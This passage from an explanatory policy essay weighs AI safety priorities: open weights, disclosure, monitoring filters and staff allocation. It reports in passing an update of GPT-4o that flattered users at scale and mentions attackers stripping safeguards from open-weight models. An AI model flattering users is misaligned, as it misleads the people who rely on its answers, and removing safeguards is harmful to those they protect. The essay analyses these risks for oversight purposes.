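The scheme justifies testing for catastrophic risks before release without requiring an exact probability. It also keeps slow harms from being neglected, such as poorer learning that would not have looked like an emergency in any single lesson. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who had practised with an AI tutor that could give them answers later scored about 17 per cent lower in exams without it than students who had never used AI.

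The conference set no numerical thresholds, so two officials who accept the scheme can still disagree about where a risk belongs. In the case of the GPT-4o update, for example, one flattering answer is a local problem that a developer can correct, but flattering answers to hundreds of millions of people in the same weekend are an urgent and widespread problem. Officials also have to know about a risk before they can sort it. The conference recommends reviewing priorities as evidence changes, which would have helped OpenAI more after the launch than before it.

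### Where the agendas conflict

Releasing a model's weights openly creates one of the hardest conflicts to resolve. Anyone can download, adapt and examine an open-weight model, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a developer. Open weights also help research on loss of control. Li and colleagues could retrain Alibaba's Qwen models for their study because the weights were public. But attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, whereas OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer could reasonably publish the weights of weaker models and hold back those of models with dangerous abilities, but it would still need to decide what level of danger rules out release.

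Disclosure causes a similar problem. People harmed by a chatbot need to know what the company knew, and OpenAI's account of its mistake can help other developers avoid it. An equally detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers. Companies can often publish that a fault exists and how serious it is while keeping the method secret. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The figure shows outsiders the scale of the work but not how to break in. But a company can also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing fault, so somebody outside it has to be able to see the full evidence.

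Privacy conflicts with monitoring most sharply when the danger is rare. Suppose a filter checks the conversations of 850 million weekly users, detects 99 per cent of the people it is meant to find, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. If ten users are planning an attack, the filter will probably find all ten, along with about 85,000 innocent people. If it instead looks for signs of suicidal planning, which OpenAI found in 0.15 per cent of users, it will correctly flag nearly 1.3 million people and wrongly flag about 85,000, so about 94 per cent of its flags will be correct.

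This filter's accuracy is invented, but the difference comes from how common the two dangers are. A company looking for attackers has to intrude on thousands of harmless users for each attacker it finds. A search for people in distress produces far fewer false alarms for each real case, but staff who read those conversations would learn very private things, and users might stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew. An automatic message with a crisis line number is much less intrusive than a report to the police, so developers could reasonably send one on weaker evidence than they would need for a report.

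### Dividing a fixed safety staff

Staff time is limited too. Suppose a developer has 60 safety specialists and assigns 30 to catastrophic risk and 30 to harm to users. It then considers moving some of them to a shared monitoring team. Each member of the shared team does a fraction c of a specialist's work on catastrophic risk and, at the same time, a fraction u of a specialist's work on harm to users. With S people on the shared team, the effective number of staff is

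catastrophic-risk specialists + c × S

for catastrophic risk, and

user-harm specialists + u × S

for harm to users. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Catastrophic-risk specialists | User-harm specialists | Shared staff | Effective staff on catastrophic risk | Effective staff on user harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Monitoring helps both equally (c = 0.7, u = 0.7) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 34 | 34 |
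| Monitoring mostly helps users (c = 0.2, u = 0.9) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| The same monitoring, with six specialists reassigned | 26 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 32 |

If monitoring helps both kinds of work equally, both gain. If it mostly helps users, work on catastrophic risk loses a fifth of its effective staff, even though the developer took the same number of specialists from each side. Moving six specialists from user harm to catastrophic risk corrects this and still leaves the work on user harm slightly better off than before. In general, a shared team can benefit both sides only if c + u is greater than 1.

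The rule works whatever division the developer starts from, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can use it. It does not determine what that starting division should be. It is also limited because some specialists cannot do each other's work. For example, a biologist who tests whether a model could help make a weapon cannot replace a clinician who judges its answers to suicidal users. A sensible developer would set a minimum for each kind of specialist work and delay a release if it could not meet them all.

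The total number of safety staff can also change. Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to such projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, so it did not have to take them from work protecting current users.
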